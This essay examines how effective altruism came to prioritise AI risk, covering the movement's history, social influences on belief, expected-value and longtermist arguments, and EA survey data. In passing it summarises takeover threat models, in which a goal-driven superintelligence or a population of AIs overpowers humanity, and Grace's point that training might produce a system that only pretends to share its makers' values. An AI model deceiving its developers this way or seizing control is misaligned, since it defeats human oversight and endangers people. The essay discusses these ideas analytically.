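# How social dynamics shape belief in AI risk within effective altruism

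## Effective altruism and how AI became one of its causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. It took shape around 2010, mostly among people who wanted to donate effectively to the world's poor. Many of its most involved members now consider AI risk the top priority. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Members usually attribute this change to arguments about AI risk. Another explanation is that the change comes from who joins the community and what the community rewards, and both explanations can be true of the same person.

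### Origins and organisations

Effective altruism's moral starting point is older than the movement. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), written during a refugee crisis in East Bengal, argues that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer held that this duty doesn't depend on distance or on how many other people could help and don't, so a stranger on another continent has the same claim as the child in the pond. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that people who spend the money on fashionable clothes instead do wrong.

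The principle calls for giving but doesn't specify where. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, came to that question as a graduate student through a project comparing public health programmes by the years of life each could save. Ord told the journalist Dylan Matthews for Vox's *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force* (2022) that the best programmes were about 10,000 times better than the worst. At that ratio, $50,000 spent on the best programme does ten times as much good as $50 million spent on the worst, so the choice of charity can matter far more than the size of the gift.

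In the United States, eight friends in the finance industry had run into the same problem from the donor's side. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), they asked private foundations which charities work, and the foundations refused to share what they had learned. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few. By 2011 it had settled on charities working in global health, which here means work on health and poverty in low-income countries.

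Ord and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members pledge to give away at least 10 percent of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year, and membership passed 1,000 in 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015). By 2024 it had 9,602 members. In 2011 MacAskill and a student, Ben Todd, founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The two groups wanted to incorporate under one charity and needed a name for it. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) recalls a vote in December 2011 in which "Centre for Effective Altruism" beat "Rational Altruist Community" and about a dozen other names. He had thought the phrase too abstract to catch on.

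Neither the name nor the idea of effective altruism specifies a cause. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill wanted a definition that people with many different moral views could accept. Members therefore have to compare whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide where money and work do the most good, which they call cause prioritisation. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, listed its three dominant causes in an AFP explainer that The Standard published in October 2026: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which he called "the most controversial one". Global catastrophic risk includes AI and pandemics.

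No one has formal authority over effective altruism. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes the movement as having no leader or spokesperson, and the Centre for Effective Altruism as supporting it without directing it. But the Centre has lately become more ambitious. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), its chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, describe a strategy of "stewardship" that includes setting common goals and steering towards them. Large donors also have influence. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna set up a foundation that partnered with GiveWell in 2011. The partnership led to Open Philanthropy, which was the movement's largest funder for years and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving.

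### The worry about AI and where it came from

The fear that AI could end humanity reached EA from a neighbouring community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer, has warned of it since the 2000s, and the Singularity Institute, a charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formed around this concern. Karnofsky (2012) set out the Institute's argument in steps before criticising it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every important way. It will probably act to maximise some goal, and people will be too weak to stop it from reshaping the world to that end. The things humans value are a tiny subset of what a machine could aim at, so unless its builders take great care over the goal, the machine will pursue something else and in effect wipe humanity out. Someone should therefore work out beforehand how to specify a safe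 goal.

Later versions of the argument assume less. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) presented Karnofsky's more recent thinking for 80,000 Hours, including his claim that AIs might take over even if they were no smarter than humans, partly through a population explosion of AIs. AI safety is the research, policy and advocacy that try to prevent such outcomes.

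Yudkowsky's readers became the rationalist community, which grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and tries to reason carefully, with explicit probabilities. It has overlapped heavily with EA from the start, according to *History of effective altruism*, the movement's own account on its main discussion site, the EA Forum. Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the vote in Oxford. Staff of MIRI and GiveWell attended the first EA Summit, held near San Francisco in 2013, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype developer who became a major funder of AI safety, gave a keynote.

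A group of people was already concerned about AI before EA compared it with other causes, and they went to the same meetings and read the same websites as the people comparing malaria charities. This has no bearing on whether the concern is correct, but it means that members encountered the argument and a group of confident believers at the same time, so it is hard to tell afterwards which persuaded them.

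### From the margins to the centre

In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) judged that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, but said it was open to changing its mind. One reader objected that the problem did not suit GiveWell's standard methods at all. Another, Nick Beckstead, had many questions about existential risks and wanted to hear more. Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis later drew many effective altruists towards longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a key consideration, or the most important one, in doing good.

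Karnofsky's fuller critique followed in May 2012 and made two main objections. The first was that switching on the Institute's machine would probably end in disaster, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof that its goal was safe. Karnofsky put the chance above 90 percent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. The second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that a very intelligent system could also be a "tool" that reports its calculations, and would then have no goal of its own that might lead it to deceive anyone.

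Opinion in the movement shifted over the next few years. The EA Forum's history credits *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, with getting many members interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy began to fund work on existential risk at about that time. Global poverty was still the most popular cause in the first survey of members in 2014, but Matthews left the 2015 EA Global conference worried by how much of the talk concerned AI. Karnofsky (2016), by then leading Open Philanthropy's work, described in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* how he had moved from sceptic to advocate on AI risk, and named this as a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on the area. Because the movement had few large funders, one person's change of mind could redirect a good deal of money.

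The movement kept growing until 2022. In August 2022, Matthews estimated the resources behind it at roughly $26.6 billion. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had taken up EA as a student and gone into finance to give away his earnings, was worth about $12.8 billion and had promised almost all of it to EA causes. Longtermist work and existential risk received about a third of EA funding in 2022. That November, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and a foundation that had funded many EA projects closed with it. In 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

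The damage showed in engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes, which fell moderately through 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20 to 25 percent in 2025, according to *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026). EA Global conferences drew 2,943 people in 2025, up from 2,294 the year before. These figures count only people who used one organisation's services, so they are a rough guide to the movement's size, but they suggest that the people who make serious commitments number in the thousands. In a community that small, many of the central figures can know one another. Karnofsky, for example, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, its president. Dario Amodei denies being part of the movement.

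By late 2026, AI had become the cause outsiders knew EA for. In September, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council that no state or company could manage the risks alone, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). In an editorial that the Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist called the movement dangerous but credited it with repeatedly predicting correctly how fast AI would advance. It also thought many recent safety incidents resembled scenarios from EA blogs of years before. The Trump administration's turn against EA did much to bring about the return described in The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*. Zachary Robinson, the Centre's chief executive, told AFP that AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause, but that global health has received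 much more money for many years.

### How a community changes what people believe

People who learn an argument from their community can check each step for themselves. If the steps hold up, the conclusion no longer depends on who supplied them. This applies to Singer's pond argument, and to the case for AI risk when a reader goes through it line by line.

People can also learn from what others believe. If many careful people have studied a question and agree, their agreement is evidence even for someone who has never heard their reasons. Adopting a belief on that basis, without judging the reasons oneself, is called deference. It is often sensible, and most people have no other basis for their beliefs about vaccines or bridges. Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree know the subject and reached their views independently.

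Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk partly because he changed how he interpreted other people's views. At first, the question that mattered most to him was why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He guessed that they had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain, perhaps that AI could be designed as a tool rather than an agent, so he counted their lack of concern as evidence against AI risk. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence was weak evidence. He also came to think that excitement among effective altruists predicted which causes would look good after investigation better than he had expected. Their excitement about AI risk therefore counted in its favour, based on a track record he had been in a position to check.

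Social reward works differently, because approval and disapproval are not evidence of whether a claim is true. Members may gain friends, invitations or jobs by voicing one view and lose them by voicing another. Singer wrote in 1972 that what people are likely to do depends greatly on what those around them do and expect. He was writing about giving, and hoped to put the effect to good use by raising expectations. Dissent can also be rewarded. Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute became the most-upvoted article LessWrong had ever had, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, and the Institute's director accepted much of it. This case may not be typical, because Karnofsky ran an organisation whose recommendation the Institute would have been glad to have. A student with the same doubts might have been received less warmly.

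The share of a group that holds an opinion can also change without anyone changing their mind. If half of a hundred members put AI first and forty of the others leave, the share who put AI first rises from 50 to 83 percent. This is a selection effect, and it also affects who joins. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher, told AFP that a movement built on data appeals more easily to engineers and software developers than to humanities graduates. Separating selection from persuasion requires following the same people over time. Some persuasion certainly took place, since 22 percent of respondents to the 2019 survey of members reported having switched to the long-term future or existential risk since joining, but a survey of current members cannot count the people who had left.

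In practice the influences occur together. When a respected researcher gives a conference talk on AI risk, the audience hears reasons and also learns that a clever person believes the conclusion. They can tell from the applause how others there feel about it, and anyone who finds the idea absurd may not come next year. People's own accounts do not always show which influence changed their minds. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at EA Global in 2026, told AFP about finding the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" at first and being "totally wrong about it". Brandes may have been persuaded by the arguments, by trust in the people making them, or by watching AI improve.

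Social rewards can also lead people to say things they don't believe, or to keep quiet about things they do. Believing something means expecting it to be true and acting accordingly when nobody is watching. The Centre for Effective Altruism's report for 2025 gives a small example of someone hiding her sympathies rather than exaggerating them. A job candidate had been reluctant to apply for anything that would put EA on her résumé. Then she read an April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves merely "EA-adjacent", felt embarrassed, and applied to the Centre. Her sympathies probably changed little, but she saw the social consequences of admitting them differently.

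Effective altruists learn what their peers believe mainly from what their peers say. If some people express more confidence about AI risk than they have, or keep their doubts to themselves, everyone who defers to the apparent consensus is relying on misleading evidence, though they may do so in good faith.

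## The argument for putting AI ahead of other causes

The case for prioritising AI starts from the same two premises as the case for malaria nets. Members probably hold these premises already, so they can start checking the case from there without relying on anyone else's opinion. The first is impartiality, which in Peter Singer's example means that a stranger on another continent counts for as much as a child drowning in a nearby pond. The second is maximisation, which means that limited money and working time should go where they do the most good. The second premise goes further than Singer did in 1972, since someone can accept a duty to give a great deal without accepting a duty to find the best possible use for it.

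Maximisation appeals to donors because charities differ so much in cost-effectiveness. Ord's ratio of 10,000 compared the best health programmes with the worst. According to Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*, experts think the most cost-effective charities do about 100 times as much good per dollar as the average charity.

To compare whole problems, effective altruists usually look at scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets now. In the right units, the three multiply together:

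good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. An extra $1 million adds 10 percent to a field that spends $10 million a year, and 0.01 percent to one that spends $10 billion. AI safety used to look extremely neglected. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature in 34th Street, a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, follows a student who learned at a summer programme that the field had around 100 researchers, while thousands worked on making AI more capable.

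AI risk also scores high on scale, since a catastrophe could kill everyone. The case is weakest on tractability. People sometimes neglect a problem because nobody knows how to make progress on it, and in that case its neglectedness is no reason to fund it. The framework helps people identify which quantity they disagree about, but they have to get the numbers elsewhere.

### The break-even calculation

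Effective altruists usually compare causes by expected value. Clatterbuck (2024) explains the method in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on work by the research group Rethink Priorities. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. A donation to AI safety probably leaves most of these outcomes unchanged. But it may slightly lower the probability of the worst one, which is so much worse than the others that even a slight change could outweigh everything a malaria charity achieves.

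The benchmark comes from global health. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* estimates that saving a life costs from $3,500 with vitamin A supplements to $5,500 with mosquito nets. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and expects the programmes it supported to save about 86,000 lives, at an average of just under $5,000 each, which is within that range.

At $5,000 a life, $1 million saves 200 lives. If extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, $1 million of AI work does as much good in expectation when

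200 = 8,000,000,000 × (cut in the probability of extinction)

The AI work therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 2.5 in 100 million. For $1 billion, the threshold is 2.5 in 100,000.

The malaria side of this comparison can change a little. GiveWell (2024) said it generally expects the cost of saving a life to rise. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledges that new money on this scale lowers the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's further grants. If the cost per life doubled to $10,000, the AI work would need to cut the risk by only half as much. Counting years of life instead of lives would mean it had to cut the risk by more, because a child saved from malaria has more years ahead than the average adult.

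These adjustments are small compared with the uncertainty about how much AI work reduces risk. Researchers can test malaria medicine by comparing deaths among children who receive it and children who don't. They can't run a similar trial to measure how much a grant lowers the chance of extinction, so donors have to rely on judgement. Clatterbuck reports that in surveys, researchers who study existential risk typically say an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion. At the bottom of that range, $1 billion of AI work saves 80,000 people in expectation, compared with 200,000 through malaria charities. At the top, it saves 8 million. By these estimates, AI work could be anywhere from 0.4 to 40 times as effective as malaria work.

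Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities built a more careful model, which Clatterbuck describes. It counts only the next 120 to 180 years and allows for the work doing nothing or backfiring. In one scenario, a project has a 20 percent chance of affecting the risk, and any effect has a 55 percent chance of being good. That makes an 11 percent chance of helping and a 9 percent chance of doing harm. If the harm would be as large as the help, the expected benefit would be only 2 percent of what the project achieves when it goes well. Duffy assumed that the harm would be smaller. Malaria nets were about as good as projects that cut the risk by less than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, while projects with much larger effects were 10 to 50 times better than nets. Even under the most favourable assumptions, projects were only about 100 times better than nets.

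The argument doesn't require caring about people who don't exist yet. Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum, notes that many people justify work on AI by the danger to the present generation and may not accept longtermism. This version of the argument makes AI a strong candidate for top priority, but reasonable people's estimates can fall on either side of the threshold for putting it first.

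### Counting people who do not exist yet

The longtermist version reaches a more dramatic result by increasing the number of people at stake. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10^23 human beings. On that estimate, each second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom concluded that safety still matters far more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay loses little compared with never settling them. He defined an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

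Bostrom also considered people who think that extinction is bad only for those it kills. On this view, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he placed in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else, and what to work on would depend on where a person was best placed to contribute. However, if some people now alive might live long enough to share in the wealth of the galaxies, they have far more to lose from extinction, but they may also die of old age while waiting. Someone who reasons this way therefore wants advanced technology to be safe but also to arrive soon.

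*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is the fullest academic defence of longtermism. "Strong" means that the far future is the most important consideration, not just one among several. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper separates a claim about the value of actions from a claim about what people ought to do. The distinction matters because someone can agree that an action would have the best effects but deny that anyone has to do it.

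*The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) shows that the expected number of future people is large even on cautious assumptions. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of lasting the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number is at least 100 trillion, or 10^14. Greaves and MacAskill put any reasonable estimate at 10^24 or more when it allows for space settlement or digital minds.

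| People counted | Cut in extinction risk at which $1 million of AI work matches 200 lives saved |
|---|---|
| 8 billion, those alive now | 2.5 in 100 million |
| 10^14 | 2 in 10^12 |
| 10^16 | 2 in 10^14 |
| 10^24 | 2 in 10^22 |

Counting 10^16 people instead of only those now alive makes the required reduction more than a million times smaller. Almost any project with a plausible story about how it might help will meet that threshold. It is also hard to say what evidence could show that a project fails, since nobody can tell a reduction of 2 in 10^14 from none.

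### Tiny probabilities and doubtful futures

Many people distrust the method itself when it leads to conclusions like this. As Clatterbuck points out, a benefit that is half as likely but twice as large has the same expected value. By this method, then, a large enough prize always justifies giving up a certain good for a minute chance of winning it. Philosophers call a theory with this consequence fanatical. In Pascal's mugging, a well-known example, a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet, and you hand it over because you can't be completely sure he is lying.

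Greaves and MacAskill considered this objection and judged that the basic case survives it. Members who worry about AI can also reply more simply that the risk may not be tiny. 34th Street Magazine cites a forecasting study in which sceptical superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 7.6 percent chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100. Their definition of catastrophe covered a collapse in average happiness as well as the death of more than half of humanity. I think this reply only partly succeeds.

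The danger from AI may be large while any one donor makes only a tiny difference to it, and donors choose a cause based on the difference they can make.

Caution can favour either preventing extinction or global health, depending on what a person is cautious about. According to Clatterbuck, people who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes have even more reason to work on preventing extinction than people who maximise expected value. People who hate the thought of their money achieving nothing, or who dislike betting on unknown probabilities, will lean towards global health. Clatterbuck became more averse to unknown probabilities during the project, after seeing how much the estimates depended on precise values for things nobody knows.

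David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts much of the argument's ethics but disputes its estimates. Thorstad spent three years at an Oxford institute connected to the movement, under a contract that reserved half the time for longtermism. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad called the argument from the size of the future "a decent argument". Thorstad objects to how longtermists calculate that size and their influence on it.

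Thorstad argues that longtermists often base their population estimates on how many people the planet or the universe could hold, although birth rates may leave the actual number far lower. Thorstad also argues that a project can lower the chance that humanity ever dies out early only if it makes every later century safer as well as this one, and a grant made today mostly affects the next few decades.

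The criticism that changes the numbers most is about background risk, meaning the risk from everything else that could end humanity later. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, humanity can expect to last about one century divided by that risk. At 10 percent a century, that is ten centuries, or 100 billion people if ten billion live in each. The $1 million of AI work then has to cut the risk by 2 in a billion. That target is only about 12 times easier than 2.5 in 100 million, whereas counting 10^16 people made it more than a million times easier. Reaching 10^16 people on the same assumptions requires a risk of about one in a million per century.

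Longtermists reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will drop steeply once people learn to manage dangerous technology or spread to other planets. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a drop is poor. The size of the stakes depends heavily on this assumption. Arvo Muñoz Morán, a colleague of Clatterbuck, found that the future was worth 110 million times more if risk falls and the value of each period grows very fast than if both stay constant. So someone who thinks the stakes are astronomical has to be alarmed about this century and very optimistic about those that follow. That combination could be right, but defending it takes more than pointing out that the future is long.

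Thorstad's criticisms barely weaken the version of the argument that counts only people alive today. That version depends on how dangerous AI really is.

### Disputes over the risk itself

Suppose that $1 billion of safety work could remove one percent of the total risk from AI. It would then remove 10 basis points of extinction risk if the chance of extinction from AI is 10 percent, and 0.1 basis points if the chance is 0.1 percent. These figures are the top and bottom of the range in the surveys. A lower estimate of the danger therefore makes safety work proportionally less valuable in the comparison with malaria.

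*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is the most systematic list of such doubts from someone close to the community. Grace, who works on the research project AI Impacts, starts from much the same steps as the argument Karnofsky set out in 2012: superhuman AI would pursue goals, the goals would probably be disastrous for humans, and humans would lose control. Grace looks for gaps in this case but allows that someone may be able to fill them.

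The argument depends heavily on what it means to have a goal. A system that always does whatever best serves some fixed aim has reason to seize any resource that might help, which is why almost any aim could make it deadly. But a system can reliably produce a result without behaving this way. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of simple reflexes and keeps the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so. If strongly goal-driven systems tend to cause trouble, businesses have a reason to buy less goal-driven ones.

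Grace also questions whether an AI's goals would be so bad. Humans differ in their values, and most people don't regard that as a catastrophe, so an AI whose values were only slightly off might be tolerable. Some writers reply that human values are fragile, and that leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, would ruin the future. Grace compares this with drawing a face and forgetting the nose. A child working from memory might do it, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Grace concedes one serious exception: training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share its makers' values.

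Part of Grace's 2022 argument has dated. She described a possible world in which demand was mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Companies now sell agents that, as 34th Street Magazine notes, run commands on a user's computer and build whole applications. That weakens the hope that the market would avoid systems that pursue goals. It doesn't show that these agents try to control everything that could help them, and it doesn't affect the points about values and faces.

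Violet Hour raises a related doubt about how people combine the steps. Some who expect disaster argue that any one of many things could cause it, so survival requires everything to go right. Violet Hour replies that they have to show that each one would be enough to cause disaster. For example, humanity is not obviously doomed if it has less than 20 years to prepare, because the technical problem might be fairly easy and competent people might be working on it.

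AI could also be dangerous without having goals of its own. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI pursuing the wrong goals from people misusing AI or causing an accident with it. They cite researchers who got a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Grace's objections don't apply to misuse or accidents, though killing everyone with a weapon may be harder than killing a great many people.

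Swoboda and colleagues also examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. They find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Thorstad's version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. Thorstad believes lobbying over existential risk set off a backlash against AI regulation in general, which also defeated rules on fraud and deepfakes. If that is correct, some AI safety work has done harm, and the chance of backfire in Duffy's model should be high.

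### Uncertainty about values

Someone could accept all the estimates and still reject the ethical argument. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania who took up Singer's ideas as a student, told 34th Street Magazine that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" once future people count in full. He thinks there are strong arguments for improving the lives of people who exist rather than creating new people, though he agrees that risks to humanity's survival deserve more attention than they used to get.

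Few people are certain which future people count morally, and some respond by weighing moral theories by how likely they are to be right. This tends to favor the longtermist view. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that only people now alive matter, and gives a 1 percent chance to the view that all 10^16 future people count equally. One percent of 10^16 is 10^14, so the threshold for the AI work is 2 in 10^12, and they would direct their money based on a view they almost entirely reject. Some philosophers take this as a reason to act on the theory they find most convincing. Others would give each theory a share of the resources, roughly as a parliament gives seats to parties.

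Worldview diversification is a practical form of the second idea. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, developed it as a way to put substantial money behind each of several plausible sets of values and assumptions, even when one promises far more expected value than the others. One reason is diminishing returns, since a large funder uses up the best opportunities in any one area. Another is a kind of fairness, since people who held the different worldviews might agree to share the money if they did not know in advance which would come out ahead. Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, so it clearly does not decide its funding by the longtermist calculation alone.

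Donors who diversify have no agreed way to set each cause's share. The argument from diminishing returns also hardly applies to someone who donates $1,000 a year, because that is too little to exhaust the opportunities in any cause. They could still split their gift because they doubt that one theory should decide everything.

### From the best cause to the only excusable one

Longtermist philosophers have sometimes presented the conclusion as a duty. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people are morally required to do longtermist work because its benefits are large and the personal sacrifices comparatively small. An effective altruist who accepts this argument but works on something else seems mistaken or weak-willed.

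Hazem Hassan, the president of the University of Pennsylvania's EA club, had planned to become an entrepreneur, donate his income and perhaps go into politics. The forecast of 7.6 percent, or about one in 13, made him reconsider. According to 34th Street Magazine, he thought a risk that large left little excuse for any career except AI safety. He thought lowering the odds from one in 13 to one in 13.1 would obviously be worth it.

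It would be, if one career could do that, but the step from 13 to 13.1 is a cut of almost six basis points. By the estimates in the surveys that Clatterbuck cites, a cut of that size would take effective projects costing between $600 million and $60 billion. The calculation is a compelling reason for humanity to work on the problem, but a much weaker guide to what one student should do. Students talking in a club can easily move from the first conclusion to the second, because the size of the danger is more vivid than the size of one person's contribution.

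The community has a recognised limit on how much members owe. Astral Codex Ten's *The One Comment All The Real Effective Altruists Had About “The Altruists”*, a post on a blog that many members read, describes people who are terrified that they aren't doing enough, and who feel guiltier with every life that a small luxury could have saved. The blogger's solution is to give away 10 percent of his income, as members of Giving What We Can pledge to do, and otherwise stop worrying. The pledge covers only how much to give, so a member who has met it can still face the question of why the money isn't going to the best cause.

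The argument is that people should do the most good they can, and AI is the most important problem, so each of them should work on AI or give to it. This is not valid, because even if AI is the most important problem, a particular person's next year of work or next dollar might do more good elsewhere. If the average person does ten times as much good in AI safety as in global health, a malaria researcher who is 20 times better suited to malaria should keep working on it. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism is about a small set of risks and choices, and about the value of adding resources now. That case can succeed without covering every career or donation.

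Replacing the premise makes the argument valid. If a particular person's next dollar would do the most good in AI safety, and that person ought to do the most good, then the dollar should go there. But someone has to establish the new premise separately for each person, and it depends on the estimate of risk reduction, which nobody can measure. Two members who both maximise expected value can put that estimate on opposite sides of the threshold without either making a reasoning error. They might also both be wrong to compare only AI and global health. Clatterbuck, using Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much animals can feel, reports that campaigns to free hens from cages did at least as well as work on existential risk in every plausible scenario over the next few generations.

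People also tend to demand an explanation from only one side. Violet Hour points out that recommending global health depends on particular values and assumptions about evidence, just as recommending AI does. Members may find it easier to question the other side's assumptions than their own. Violet Hour suggests that people who pride themselves on careful thinking find it painful to discover a fault in their reasoning, even when the discovery is good news. Someone who has spent years on AI safety and learns that the risk was always small has a reason to be relieved, but also has to accept that the work was worth less than they believed.

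## What members believe and what they think other members believe

Effective altruists disagree about how high a priority AI should be. The best evidence of how much they disagree comes from the EA Survey, which is open to anyone involved in the movement. Rethink Charity started the survey in 2014, and Rethink Priorities now runs it. The latest edition listed on the EA Forum's page *Effective Altruism Survey* is from 2024. Its results on causes came out in December 2025 and draw on roughly 1,850 respondents (Ballan, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*).

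### Two causes at the top

Respondents rated each cause on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority. About 70 percent rated AI risks as the top priority or close to it, and about 70 percent rated global health that highly too. Slightly more respondents rated AI risks as the top priority (35 percent) than global health (30 percent).

Respondents could give several causes the same rating, and many did. If 70 percent rate one cause highly and 70 percent rate another highly, at least 40 percent must rate both highly. So a large share of members don't treat malaria and AI as competing priorities, although a donor who maximises expected value would usually have to pick one.

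Biosecurity, which covers pandemics and biological attacks, came next on average, though only 15 percent put it first, compared with 21 percent who put animal welfare first. Opinion on climate change was more divided, with 35 percent wanting it at or near the top and 38 percent thinking it should get at most some resources.

In 2015 global health was clearly the highest-rated cause. AI's average rating has risen steadily since then, and by 2024 the two were level. Most causes peaked in 2020 and have fallen back. Between 2022 and 2024 only AI and animal welfare gained, so whatever is changing members' priorities doesn't favour AI alone.

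The mix of survey respondents has also changed. In the discussion below *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), David Moss of Rethink Priorities said that members who rate their own engagement as considerable or high made up 44 percent of respondents in 2019 and 55 percent in 2022. These highly engaged members favour AI more than others do, so their growing share would raise AI's average rating even if nobody changed their mind. The effect is probably small. In 2024, highly engaged members wanted longtermist causes to get about nine percentage points more of the movement's resources than other respondents did. With that gap, an 11-point rise in their share of respondents would raise the average allocation to these causes by about one point. AI's rating also rose within both groups between 2019 and 2022.

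Support for work on AI is broader than support for longtermism. In 2022, 46 percent of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 percent disagreed. The answers formed two peaks, and average agreement fell slightly by 2024. If no more than 46 percent still agreed by then, roughly a quarter of respondents or more rated AI at or near the top without agreeing with that statement. They may accept the version of the argument that counts only people alive today.

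Respondents who rated AI highly were more likely to be comfortable with projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal, as 66 percent of all respondents were in 2022. They were also more likely to believe that most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds, which only 27 percent of all respondents endorsed. In 2024, respondents who rated AI highly also tended to reject the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. That fits Karnofsky's conclusion that no established field had the relevant expertise. These respondents may still trust other effective altruists, so the result doesn't show that they think for themselves.

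### Engagement and leadership

Respondents to the 2024 survey also said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, they would give a little over a third to longtermist causes and about the same to near-term causes that help humans, such as global health. But less engaged and highly engaged members gave nearly opposite answers, and people who run the movement's organisations favoured longtermist causes more than either group did.

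| Who answered in 2024 | Share for longtermist causes | Share for near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| Less engaged members | 29.7% | 45.8% |
| Highly engaged members | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| 25 people at a leaders' meeting | 45.2% | 22.6% |

The last row comes from a survey that Rethink Priorities ran at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum. Both surveys counted global catastrophic risks as longtermist, so respondents who worry about AI only because it threatens people alive today probably also classed it as longtermist.

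The EA Survey overrepresents highly engaged members. Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2019 the movement had about 6,500 active members, about 2,300 of them highly engaged, and that the survey reached around 40 percent of the highly engaged members and a smaller fraction of the rest. If those proportions held in 2024, the average across all active members would be about 33 percent for longtermist causes and 40 percent for near-term human ones. Global health therefore probably has more support in the movement as a whole than the headline results suggest.

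Engagement predicted priorities better than any other characteristic the researchers tested, including age, gender and year of joining. Elsey and Moss found a starker contrast in 2022 when they looked at which causes each person rated highest. Among highly engaged members, 47 percent gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes and 13 percent only to near-term ones. Among less engaged members, the figures were 26 and 31 percent.

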